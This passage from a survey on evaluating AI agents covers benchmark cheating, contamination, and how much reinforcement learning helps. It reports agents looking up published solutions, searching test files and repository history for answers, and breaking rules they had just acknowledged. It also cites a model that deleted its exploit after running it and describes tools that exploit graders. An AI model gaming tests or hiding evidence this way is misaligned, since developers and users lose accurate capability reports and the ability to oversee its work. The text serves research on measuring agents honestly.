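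With the baseline prompt, 78 of 210 passes involved cheating. The study's headline figure of 37.1% is this share, not a share of all 1,518 runs. Including failed attempts, agents tried to cheat in 167 of 506 baseline runs, and in 161 of those they searched the web for a solution. Of the 22 models, 21 cheated at least once. The exception, an older DeepSeek model, didn't solve any puzzles.

Earlier audits found much less cheating on Cybench. One cited by Kouremetis and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the Dreadnode team counted any search that included the name of the puzzle or competition as cheating, even without proof that the agent had downloaded a solution. Some of the 78 agents may have searched, found nothing useful and solved the puzzle themselves.

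The runs with the standard prompt suggest that the agents could have solved many of these puzzles without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles with the baseline prompt, only eight of them without cheating. With the standard prompt, it solved 20 without cheating. GPT-5.4 went from two clean solutions to nine. Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's baseline score of ten passes as inflated fivefold, because only two were clean. That is correct for those ten runs but misleading about the model's ability, since it solved nearly as many puzzles once the prompt ruled out cheating.

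### Three ways to count a cheated run

A tester who finds cheating in a run can count the run as a failure, exclude it, or accept the pass. In the Dreadnode data, 132 of the 506 baseline runs were clean passes and 167 involved cheating. The score is 26.1% if runs with cheating count as failures, 38.9% if they are excluded, leaving 339 runs, and 41.5% if cheated passes count as successes.

The choice had a far larger effect on METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

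| Treatment of cheated runs | Clean or total passes on Cybench, 22 models | METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 26.1% | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 38.9% | about 71 hours |
| Passes count as successes | 41.5% | over 270 hours |

METR's highest value is about 24 times its lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same. METR doesn't consider the figures robust. Its test contains few tasks long enough to measure such horizons, so a handful of runs on the longest ones can probably change the estimate by many hours.

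Each rule has a bias. Counting cheated runs as failures assumes the agent could not have succeeded honestly, which was often wrong on Cybench. Leaving them out can make the test easier, because the remaining runs may be mostly on tasks where the agent saw no need to cheat. Letting the passes stand gives credit for copied answers. The first rule produces a reasonable lower bound and the third an upper bound, as long as grading and log review introduce few other errors. To find out what the agent can do, the tester has to close the loophole and run those tasks again.

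### Instructions, log review and isolation

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to cheat. In the Dreadnode study, the share of runs with attempted cheating fell from 33.0% with the baseline prompt to 18.6% with the standard prompt and 8.5% with the severe one. Cheated passes fell from 78 to 30 and then to 11. Clean solutions rose from 26.1% of runs with the baseline prompt to 36.0% with the standard prompt and 34.4% with the severe one. In another study that Kouremetis and colleagues cite, stricter instructions reduced cheating on impossible coding tasks from over 85% to as little as 1%.

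Even with the severe prompt, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Web searches for solutions fell from 161 runs to 25, but runs in which the agent searched the test's own files or settings for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models did this only after the prompt had forbidden it. In seven runs with the severe prompt, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

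The instructions may have a measurable downside for some models, although Kouremetis and colleagues say there is none. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 of the 23 puzzles with the standard prompt but only 14 with the severe one. The team estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles through chance, so a drop of six may be real.

Reviewing logs can catch cheating that the instructions don't prevent, but it is laborious and incomplete. The Dreadnode team first used a language model as the judge, but it overlooked cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. The team added a program that searched for suspicious commands, had the judge reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and left unresolved cases to a human reviewer. The team didn't measure how many cases the full process misses. Some agents may also hide the evidence.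 Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a model, Mythos Preview, deleted its exploit after running it.

Developers don't always review their logs or publish what they find. Four of the companies in the Dreadnode study had published cybersecurity evaluations, and none reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but did not apply the same check to its cybersecurity scores.

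Isolation prevents cheating by putting the answers and the grader out of the agent's reach. In one test that Kouremetis and colleagues cite, securing the environment reduced exploits by 87.7%. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a setup in which an agent tries to improve scientific prediction models without access to the test data. A separate agent calculates the score with a standard program, so the first agent's code plays no part in the grading. Another agent reviews every trajectory, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human reviewers' verdicts. They designed these protections after a pilot study exposed several shortcuts.

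Isolation is harder to add to a finished benchmark. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch the faults that BenchJack had used, and almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when they ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable, because a patch can't easily separate a grader from an agent that runs in the same environment.

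On the four better-designed benchmarks, Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair up to three times. The exploitable share fell below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits on those two, but another attacker might still succeed. The coding tool Claude Code carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so both may have missed the same flaws.

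Isolation isn't always possible. An agent doing web research needs the web, and a coding agent usually needs to run tests. Testers then have to rely on instructions and log review, or on new tasks whose solutions nobody has published.

### Is it cheating if nobody stated the rule?

The baseline prompt in the Dreadnode study didn't forbid looking up solutions, and the team had given the agents a search tool. Calling those searches cheating assumes that the agents should have inferred a rule against them. A security specialist at work would normally look for a published solution first, and an employer would expect them to. On that view, the fault lies with the test for using old puzzles and providing a search tool without stating the rule.

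The opposing argument is that a competition puzzle implies its own rules. Entrants know that copying the answer defeats the purpose, and a capable model has learned this from its training data. Some evidence supports this argument. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models about their cheating, they acknowledged in many cases, though fewer than half, that it was not allowed. The other answers are hard to interpret, because a model may sincerely think that searching is allowed or may be denying that it did wrong.

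The effect of the standard prompt suggests both views are partly right. Stating the rule removed a little under half of the attempts, and in those cases the agents seem to have treated the search as permitted until the prompt said otherwise. The remaining attempts broke an explicit instruction, so ambiguity in the task does not excuse them.

Other exploits are objectionable even if no stated rule forbids them. A developer who asks for a bug fix doesn't want the agent to alter the tests so that they report success, and shouldn't need to forbid it. By contrast, the loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in the flight-booking task helped the customer. Whether an exploit is objectionable depends largely on whether the person who set the task would accept the result if they knew how the agent got it.

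Whether an agent is to blame for cheating often doesn't matter for the score. If a benchmark is meant to show that an agent can find an unpublished weakness, a run that copied a published solution is no evidence of that, even if the agent broke no rule. Only runs with a stated rule can show whether an agent follows instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting clean solutions next to total passes. Reports should also include the share of runs with attempted cheating and the exact wording of the rule.

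## Has the agent already seen the answers?

A benchmark is contaminated when the model has been exposed to its tasks or answers, either in training or during the test. An agent that searches the web for a published solution leaves a record of the search in its log, but a model trained on that solution can reproduce it from memory, and its log may look as if it solved the task itself.

Contamination can happen at three stages. Developers pretrain models on public text and code, which may include the benchmark. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its original tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects whose fixes and release notes are public. In reinforcement learning, a developer may use practice environments that copy a benchmark's repositories, websites or task format. During the test, an agent may find the answer online or in files the testers forgot to remove.

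A remedy for one form of contamination often does nothing for the others. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove answers a model memorized during training, and keeping the test set secret doesn't stop a developer from training on close imitations of it. A new task can't be in the training data, but an agent can still look up its solution if that solution is public.

### When practice counts as contamination

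Training on the test tasks is clearly contamination, but training on similar tasks is harder to judge because a model also acquires skills through practice. As in the earlier simulated airline example, part of the gain comes from skill and part from familiarity with one setting.

Whether an agent's familiarity with a codebase inflates its score depends on what the score is meant to measure. Suppose an agent has practised on bugs in Django. For a team that maintains Django, this can be legitimate preparation, because knowing the code is part of the skill they need. The same practice can be contamination for a company that wants help with its own private code, because the company would overestimate the agent from its score.

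Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that Anthropic trained the model on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Anthropic did no training specifically for the successor, ARC-AGI-2. On private puzzles, ARC Prize measured scores of 94.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 69.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The model had practised on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but had not seen the private ones used for scoring. The 25-point gap doesn't show how much the practice helped, since ARC-AGI-2 is also harder.

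Most contamination checks miss this kind of practice. Checking whether the model can recite the answers doesn't detect it, because the model never saw them. Nor does testing on new tasks from the same repositories, because the model is already familiar with those repositories. A better check is to test the same skill in a different setting, for example by giving a customer-service agent the usual requests at an airline with different tools and rules. If the score falls and the new setting is no harder, the agent was relying on familiarity. Developers could settle much of the question by publishing a list of their training environments.

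### Models that can recite the fix

OpenAI began to suspect contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. That knowledge is useful for programming, but here it also revealed a hidden requirement of the test.

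OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 received each task's description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model hadn't been given. A judge model rated the contamination in each reply from "none" to "strong". Since GPT-5 could have leaked the answers in its questions, another judge checked the strong cases for leaks.

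All three models recalled specific details. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, wrote out details of the description and the fix, including the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix had changed and quoted a code comment word for word. OpenAI's audit shows that each model had seen some of the benchmark, but not how much this raised the models' scores, because OpenAI published examples rather than the share of tasks affected. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

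A model that fails to recite the answer may still have seen it. It may remember which file to change without remembering the code, or the questioner may not have found the right prompt. A model can also write a short fix identical to the answer without having seen it, because two competent programmers often write the same short fix independently.

*Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a way to reduce that second error. A model compares each submitted patch with the reference and estimates the probability that it came from memory. Identical code and distinctive comments count as evidence, but overlap that any competent solver would produce does not. The tester can remove tasks above a chosen cutoff and recalculate the score. According to *Section 6*, another page of the summary, Mythos Preview's SWE-bench pass rates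 stayed stable at every cutoff, and it kept its lead over the other models. So copied patches probably don't explain its lead. This method would still miss a model that had memorized the hidden requirements and wrote its own code to meet them.

Developers now mention memorisation in the footnotes of their announcements. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites two of these footnotes. In one, Anthropic reports that its screens for memorisation flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. The other is from OpenAI and concerns SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra objects that the companies know enough to add a warning but continue to advertise the scores.

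### Rewritten and newer tasks

If a model has memorised a question, changing the details should lower the model's score. Anthropic tested this with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. According to *Section 6*, Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on rewritten ones. Memorisation therefore seems to have contributed little, unless the rewritten questions were easier.

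The method only works if the new versions are as hard as the old ones. Anthropic found many of the images from another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, in its training data. Equally hard variants were difficult to construct, so Anthropic left the benchmark out of the system card. Agent tasks are probably harder to rewrite, since a new version may need a different repository, different tests and a different reference solution.

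Another check is to compare tasks published before and after a model's training data ends. A lower score on the newer tasks may indicate contamination, but the newer tasks may simply be harder. A second model, B, whose training ended before either group appeared, can help to separate the two explanations:

estimated effect of contamination = (A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new)

Suppose model A solves 60% of 500 old tasks and 45% of 50 new ones, while B solves 40% and 35%. If neither can look up answers, B's drop of 5 points suggests the new tasks are harder, and the other 10 points of A's drop may come from contamination. This assumes that harder tasks lower both scores equally, which is doubtful for models of different ability. If all results are independent, the standard error of the 10-point estimate is also about 10 points, mainly because there are only 50 new tasks. Pairing the two models'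 results by task would reduce it somewhat.

### Repository history at Poolside

*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. A reinforcement-learning run of its model Laguna M.1 "leapt 20%" on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%. That score would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Poolside's team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed a similar jump.

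For each task, the testers gave the agent a copy of a project with its files reset to their state before a certain fix. The copy still contained the project's later history, including the fix. In one run, the agent searched that history for a function's name, found the fix and displayed it in full.

Adams and colleagues don't say whether the 20% is an increase in percentage points or a relative increase. The score rose from about 44% in the first case and from about 53% in the second. They also don't report the same model's score on cleaned tasks, so some of the increase may have come from real improvement.

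Even with the later history removed, the agent tried to copy the project from GitHub, which hosts it. When the team blocked GitHub, the agent looked in web archives and package registries, which hold released versions of the software. Some of these attempts failed. Blocking GitHub also caused trouble for the testers, because the setup and grading software downloads other packages from it, and agents have good reasons to read the code of packages that a project uses.

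Adams and colleagues also found cases where they couldn't easily say whether the agent had cheated. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, which involves a program that renders images, the agent found a small public program that solves a similar problem. The program had inspired the task but was not its solution. Adams and colleagues point out that finding similar solved problems is an important part of software engineering.

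### Scores with and without internet access

To measure how much such lookups raise scores, a tester can run the same agent with and without access to the answers. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports such a test by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. In the restricted version, the agent received a project with no history and could reach only a short list of package registries. Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro under these restrictions. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

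Cursor also had a model read all 731 of Opus 4.8's logs from the normal test, without telling it which runs had passed. The model judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the agent had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had taken the fix from the project's history.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the agent needed to look up a fix. It first passed about 637 tasks, about 401 of them with a retrieved fix. With restricted access, it passed about 534. If these include the 236 tasks it first passed without retrieving a fix, it also solved about 298 of the 401 when it could not look up the fixes. Counting every retrieved fix as a failure would have given a score of 32%, far below the 73% the agent achieved with restricted access.

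Restricting access also changed how the models compared. The table shows pass rates on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, at the highest effort setting Cursor reported for each model.

| Model | Normal access | Restricted access | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
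| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points with normal access and by 6 points with restricted access, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappeared. Composer 2.5 went from a tie with GPT-5.4 to almost 4 points behind it.

Some of the drop could come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. The result for Opus 4.6 suggests this loss is small, although newer models may make better use of documentation. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt, since Jain reports more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping. Cursor used copies of the tasks made before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history, so agents tested on the current copies have one fewer source of answers.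 A restricted test can't detect memorisation, because a model that remembers a fix can write it with or without the internet.

The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's score differed by 21.5 points between a normal test and one with controls against cheating. It adds that copying a fix uses far fewer tokens than working one out, so benchmark costs can underestimate what an agent will cost on a company's own code.

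### Reading the logs

Logs can show what an agent found and what it did next. In one task Jain describes, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq. The bug didn't appear because the machine had a later version that included the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and started searching for the fix. Another agent found a web page with the benchmark's hidden tests and reference solution.

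Anthropic used log review to correct scores on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching. A system with several Claude Opus 4.6 agents first scored 86.81%. An improved detection process later flagged 11 questions that the system had answered in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions. The system still answered eight correctly, so its score fell by 0.24 points to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered the score by 0.9 points.

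For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reran 11 flagged questions in the same way. Five answers were still correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. In both cases the company refers readers to its post on evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in BrowseComp. The corrections don't show how often the agents recognised the benchmark and how often they came across the answers by accident.

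The effect on BrowseComp is tiny compared with the one on SWE-bench Pro, probably partly because Anthropic was already blocking some websites during the test. The tasks also differ, because every SWE-bench fix taken from a public project is available in that project's repository.

Anthropic's first review missed all of these cases, so the second may have missed some too. Adams and colleagues recommend that people keep reading samples of the logs to find new kinds of cheating, because model judges catch only the kinds they are told to look for.

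A suspicious action also doesn't prove that the score is wrong. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, require evidence of three things: the test exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opens a hidden file but nothing from it reaches the submitted work, the score stands. They measure the inflation as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

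where the two terms are the scores on the same task with the shortcut and without it. The team reviewed 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks and found both exposed shortcuts and agents exploiting them in 67.0% of the logs from Frontier Science and in 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab. Where it had a score for comparison, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. These are presumably tasks on which the team had already found a shortcut, so they don't show the average inflation across the benchmarks. Without a second run or another sound comparison, G can't be calculated at all.

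Memorised answers are the hardest to find in a log. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. It submitted a published design with 60 comparisons and got full marks, but the log contained no sign that it had searched for one. This strongly suggests that the agent recalled the design, but memorisation would be much harder to detect if an agent first wrote out a plausible derivation.

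### Private tests

If nobody publishes the tasks, a model can't read them in pretraining and an agent can't find them online. But private tasks cost more because someone has to write them. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, OpenAI had experts in each field write the tasks and had trained reviewers grade the results. The company calls this "resource-intensive" but increasingly necessary. OpenAI reports that SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from both public and private repositories.

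Outsiders can't check a private test for broken tasks or unfair grading. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 68.5%. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and no details of what the test contains. Jain has a good reason for preferring private code, which is that agents can then use the internet as they would at work. But his example, CursorBench, belongs to a company that also sells a model. An independent organisation such as ARC Prize doesn't have that conflict of interest, though readers still have to trust it. Private tests also become less secret with use, because testing a model through its developer's API sends the tasks to the developer.

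### Marker strings and encryption

A marker string, or canary, is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's creators put in every file. Model developers can search their training data for it and delete any document that contains it. If a model can recite the string, its developer probably failed to remove those documents. Markers are easy to add, but they only work if model developers cooperate, and they disappear when someone copies a task without them. They also don't cover the original source of an answer, such as the Django repository that contains the fix for a SWE-bench task, even though the SWE-bench file itself may have a marker.

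Encryption or password protection keeps readable answers out of ordinary web crawls. But the grader needs the key, so anyone who can download a public benchmark's software can usually decrypt the answers, including an agent that can browse the web and run code. Once someone posts the decrypted answers elsewhere, ordinary crawls can pick them up too.

### Refreshed and generated tasks

Some benchmarks keep adding tasks. LiveCodeBench records the date of each programming problem, so testers can select those published after a model's training data ends. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live do the same with issues in code repositories.

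A task remains new only until the next models train on it. Anthropic's public web data for Opus 4.6 ran up to May 2025, and the company suspects that contamination inflated the model's 99.8% score on the 2025 edition of AIME, a school mathematics competition. A refreshed benchmark therefore needs a steady supply of tasks, and someone has to check each batch for faults. Difficulty also varies between batches, so scores from different batches aren't comparable. To compare two agents, testers have to run both on the same batch, which may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn the older model. Testers also have to restrict agents' internet access if the solutions to fresh tasks are public.

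Generated environments avoid the need to find new material. A program could create a new airline database, customer and correct answer for every run, so no answer exists before the test begins. But generated tasks tend to follow patterns, and Shao and colleagues warn that agents can infer how the generator works. They cite EdgeBench, whose developers found agents that reconstructed hidden targets from the grader's feedback or tuned their work to random seeds that the grader reused. Generated tasks may also lack the odd details of real work. If the generator is public, agent developers can use it to produce unlimited practice tasks in the exact format of the test.

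## How much of a score is due to reinforcement learning?

An agent may score higher after reinforcement learning because the training improved it or because the two tests differed in some other way. A fair comparison tests the trained model and the exact model that training started from with the same scaffold, sampling settings, tasks and test-time budget (the attempts, turns and tokens an agent may use).

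Developers often combine reinforcement learning with other kinds of training, which makes it easy to compare the finished agent with the wrong starting model. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall score of 58.6 on five tool-use benchmarks for an agent built on the open model Qwen3-8B. The model was first trained to imitate successful trajectories (supervised fine-tuning), then trained with both reinforcement learning and a second signal based on written advice about recovering from errors. The gap between Qwen3-8B and the finished agent measures the combined effect of all this training. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a tester would need the model from the end of the imitation stage and a version trained further with reinforcement learning alone.

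*OpenForgeRL* (2026) makes the first of these comparisons, using 100 trajectories from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. General shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of all tool calls, as the agent switched to tools made for the job. With another scaffold, the agent also recovered from failed commands more often, although this remained its weakest skill. Even a comparison like this doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the training algorithm, choice of data and sampling procedure also affect the result, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*.

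### DeepSWE-preview and its base model

DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers trained for coding by reinforcement learning. The ten benchmark runs per configuration by Bjarnason and colleagues include both models, so they allow four before-and-after comparisons on SWE-bench Verified:

| Scaffold and temperature | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-preview | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
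| R2E-Gym, recommended | 23.9% | 34.4% | +10.5 |
| R2E-Gym, 0 | 22.3% | 19.2% | −3.1 |
| nano-agent, recommended | 16.4% | 31.4% | +15.0 |
| nano-agent, 0 | 16.4% | 20.4% | +4.0 |

The apparent effect of training on these tasks ranges from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15. The standard error of each difference is below 0.8 points, so run-to-run variance doesn't explain the spread.

The recommended temperatures are 0.6 for Qwen3-32B and 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview. Qwen3-32B also had to choose each token from the 20 most likely ones, while DeepSWE-preview did not. Comparing the models at these settings is useful for deciding which one to use, but some of the 10.5-point difference could come from the settings. Using identical settings can also be unfair, because temperature 0 lowers DeepSWE-preview's score far more than Qwen3-32B's. A better test would try several temperatures for each model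 on separate tasks, then compare the models with each at its best temperature.

The gain from reinforcement learning depends on the scaffold. At the recommended settings, DeepSWE-preview's gain over Qwen3-32B was 4.5 points larger with nano-agent than with R2E-Gym, even though DeepSWE-preview trained with R2E-Gym and none of the models had trained with nano-agent. Switching from nano-agent to the richer R2E-Gym raised Qwen3-32B's score by 7.5 points and DeepSWE-preview's by only 3. DeepSWE-preview may have learned in training some of what R2E-Gym otherwise provides.

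### Weak baselines and random rewards

The gain from reinforcement learning looks larger if the tester underestimates the original model. A model fresh from pretraining may know an answer but not present it in the form the grader expects. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such models without worked examples in the prompt, because examples can themselves teach the model something. The models often produced unformatted or nonsensical replies, so part of the gain in pass@1 may come from learning the format.

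*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested published reasoning models under uniform conditions and found that most gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than the models' developers had claimed. Many of the claims relied on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, where one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

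Some gains remain in a fair comparison but have little to do with the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards and with deliberately useless ones. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 points when incorrect answers were rewarded, and 21.4 points with random rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

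Random rewards should have no effect under the update formula given earlier, because they push the model in every direction equally often. The paper attributes their effect to clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the model, which happens to favour text the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to reason in computer code and was more accurate when it did.

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination. When they gave the same model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, but it completed none of the questions published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. The two explanations are compatible, since training that pushes a model towards familiar text could also help it retrieve remembered answers.

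All these experiments used mathematics questions, so they don't show how much of an agent's gain is spurious. They do suggest two inexpensive controls: repeating the training with random rewards, and repeating it on a model from another family.

### New ability or more reliable sampling?

Yue and colleagues started the main dispute about what reinforcement learning adds. They compared the pass@k of models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

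Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@128. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model almost certainly solves A but never solves B. Average pass@128 therefore falls from 96% to 50%.

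Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. But a base model could reach the right number by luck over many attempts, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result there. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the base model had a sound solution for five of six and the trained model for four of six, but these counts are too small to conclude much from.

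Wen and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as a success only if a judge model accepted both the answer and the reasoning. By this metric, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems even at large k. Their result depends on the judge model, and the manual check by Yue and colleagues covers few problems.

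Other replies concern the length and design of training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model whose pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. On this account, training first adds solutions and then makes them more reliable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems instead of averages, which can fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others.

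Part of that gain could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If a tester retries only the problems the model failed every time, the model will solve some of them without any training. The control is to give the base model a second set of 256 attempts at the same problems. In the paper's other experiment, training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. That result is less open to this objection because it compares averages.

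*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also finds that the training method matters. Standard training left average pass@256 slightly below the base model's, while training that took account of what the model could already solve improved it more consistently. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model did not. Those losses matter most to users who have a checker and can run many attempts.

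Some of the disagreement is about what "new ability" means. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost any solution. "New ability" can therefore only mean that the model now finds a solution within a practical number of attempts. By that definition, reinforcement learning can add ability in mathematics, but the standard training method often removes about as much ability as it adds.

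### Evidence from agents that use tools

Yue and colleagues suggested that training with many turns of interaction might go further. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used 100 comparison questions, which need two separate searches, and 100 bridge questions, where the second search depends on the first. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who directed it. Each model had 64 attempts per question, each with up to five rounds of searching.

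The trained model solved 81 of the bridge questions at least once, and the base model solved 77. On a single attempt, however, the base model did slightly better, with 36.3% against 33.5%. This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent can do.

The evidence for an expansion is thin. The trained model gained five bridge questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. The comparison questions also show five gains and one loss. Pooling both sets gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is some evidence of a real expansion, but it doesn't support Zhai and colleagues' description of the expansion as specific to questions with dependent searches.

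A third version of the model, trained to imitate expert trajectories for the same 200 training problems, solved only 73 bridge questions. Of the ten questions that only one of the two versions solved, the reinforcement-learning version solved nine, which is hard to attribute to chance. However, their training material also differed. The imitating version saw 200 expert trajectories, while the reinforcement-learning version learned from about 16,000 of its own attempts.

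Zhai and colleagues offer an explanation that is also close to that of Yue and colleagues. They found that training shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already used occasionally. The largest change was in how the agent reasoned about the passages it retrieved, rather than in what it searched for.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026), the newest study, shows that the result also depends on the number of turns. The team, which is not the one behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, trained small Qwen3 models and measured pass@8 under different turn limits. The table shows Qwen3-8B before and after training with GRPO, a common method built on the update formula given earlier.

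| Benchmark | Base, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

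The trained model was behind on all four benchmarks with a quarter of the turns, but already ahead on all four with half. A tester using a tight step limit could therefore conclude that training had done harm, even though a generous limit would show a clear gain.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues placed the smaller Qwen3-4B and its trained version in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. After the researchers inserted a mistake, the trained model chose the better action in about two thirds of cases. On DeepCoder-MT, it completed 38.5% of the tasks with an inserted mistake, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Much of what it had learned was how to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns. That helps little if an early mistake cannot be undone, such as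 a payment to the wrong account.

This weakness does not seem inherent to reinforcement learning. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training, the 8-billion-parameter model beat its base model on all four benchmarks even with a quarter of the turns, and it kept its gains at the full limit.

### Held-out tasks, environments and domains

If an agent is tested in the environment it trained in, even a fair before-and-after comparison gives little evidence of how it will perform in new settings. Testers therefore keep some material out of training, called a held-out set. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of generality that a developer might claim for an agent. Each level needs a different held-out set. The customer-service examples here are invented.

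| What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of job under fixed conditions | New tasks of the same kind | New booking requests at the same airline |
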